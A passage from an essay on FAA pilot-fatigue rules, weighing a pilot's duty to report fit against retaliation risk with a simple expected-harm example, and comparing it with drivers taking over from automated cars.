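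The FAA records that 15 pilots wanted it to remove the duty to report for work rested, because they thought it unfairly put the whole burden of managing fatigue on them. The agency replied that responsibility was joint, since airlines had to provide a real chance to rest and pilots had to use it to sleep.

That is a fair answer about the night before a flight, but less so about the moment when the pilot decides whether to fly. At that point the airline had no duty to check whether pilots were fit, and pilots had to declare themselves fit. The FAA also refused to ban retaliation against pilots who report fatigue. It held that airlines may investigate why a pilot is tired and may act if the pilot is to blame.

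An honest pilot could therefore have a reason not to report fatigue. Suppose a report brings a 10 percent chance of a reprimand, while flying tired brings a one in 10,000 chance of an accident that she would consider 500 times as bad for herself as the reprimand. Her expected harm is equivalent to 0.1 reprimands if she reports and 0.05 if she flies, so she may fly even if she knows exactly how tired she is. The passengers would want her to report, because they share the risk of the accident but not of the reprimand.

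Defenders of these duties can reply that somebody has to be able to refuse. If pilots had no duty to stay on the ground when ill, an airline could more easily pressure them to fly, and a pilot who knew she was having dizzy spells could blame the roster. The duty can also give her a legal reason to refuse a manager. Duties on companies don't automatically solve the problem, since a supervisor in an office may know less about the wind at the bridge than the person flying there.

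It is fair to blame operators who fail to act on what they know, such as a pilot who took a sedative, read the warning and flew. It is much less fair to impose duties that people can meet only by knowing something they have had no chance to learn, such as how long they take to regain control of a car. A driver may find out that she is slow only the first time she has to take over. A carmaker can measure takeover times in hundreds of drivers and make the warning period long enough for the slow ones.
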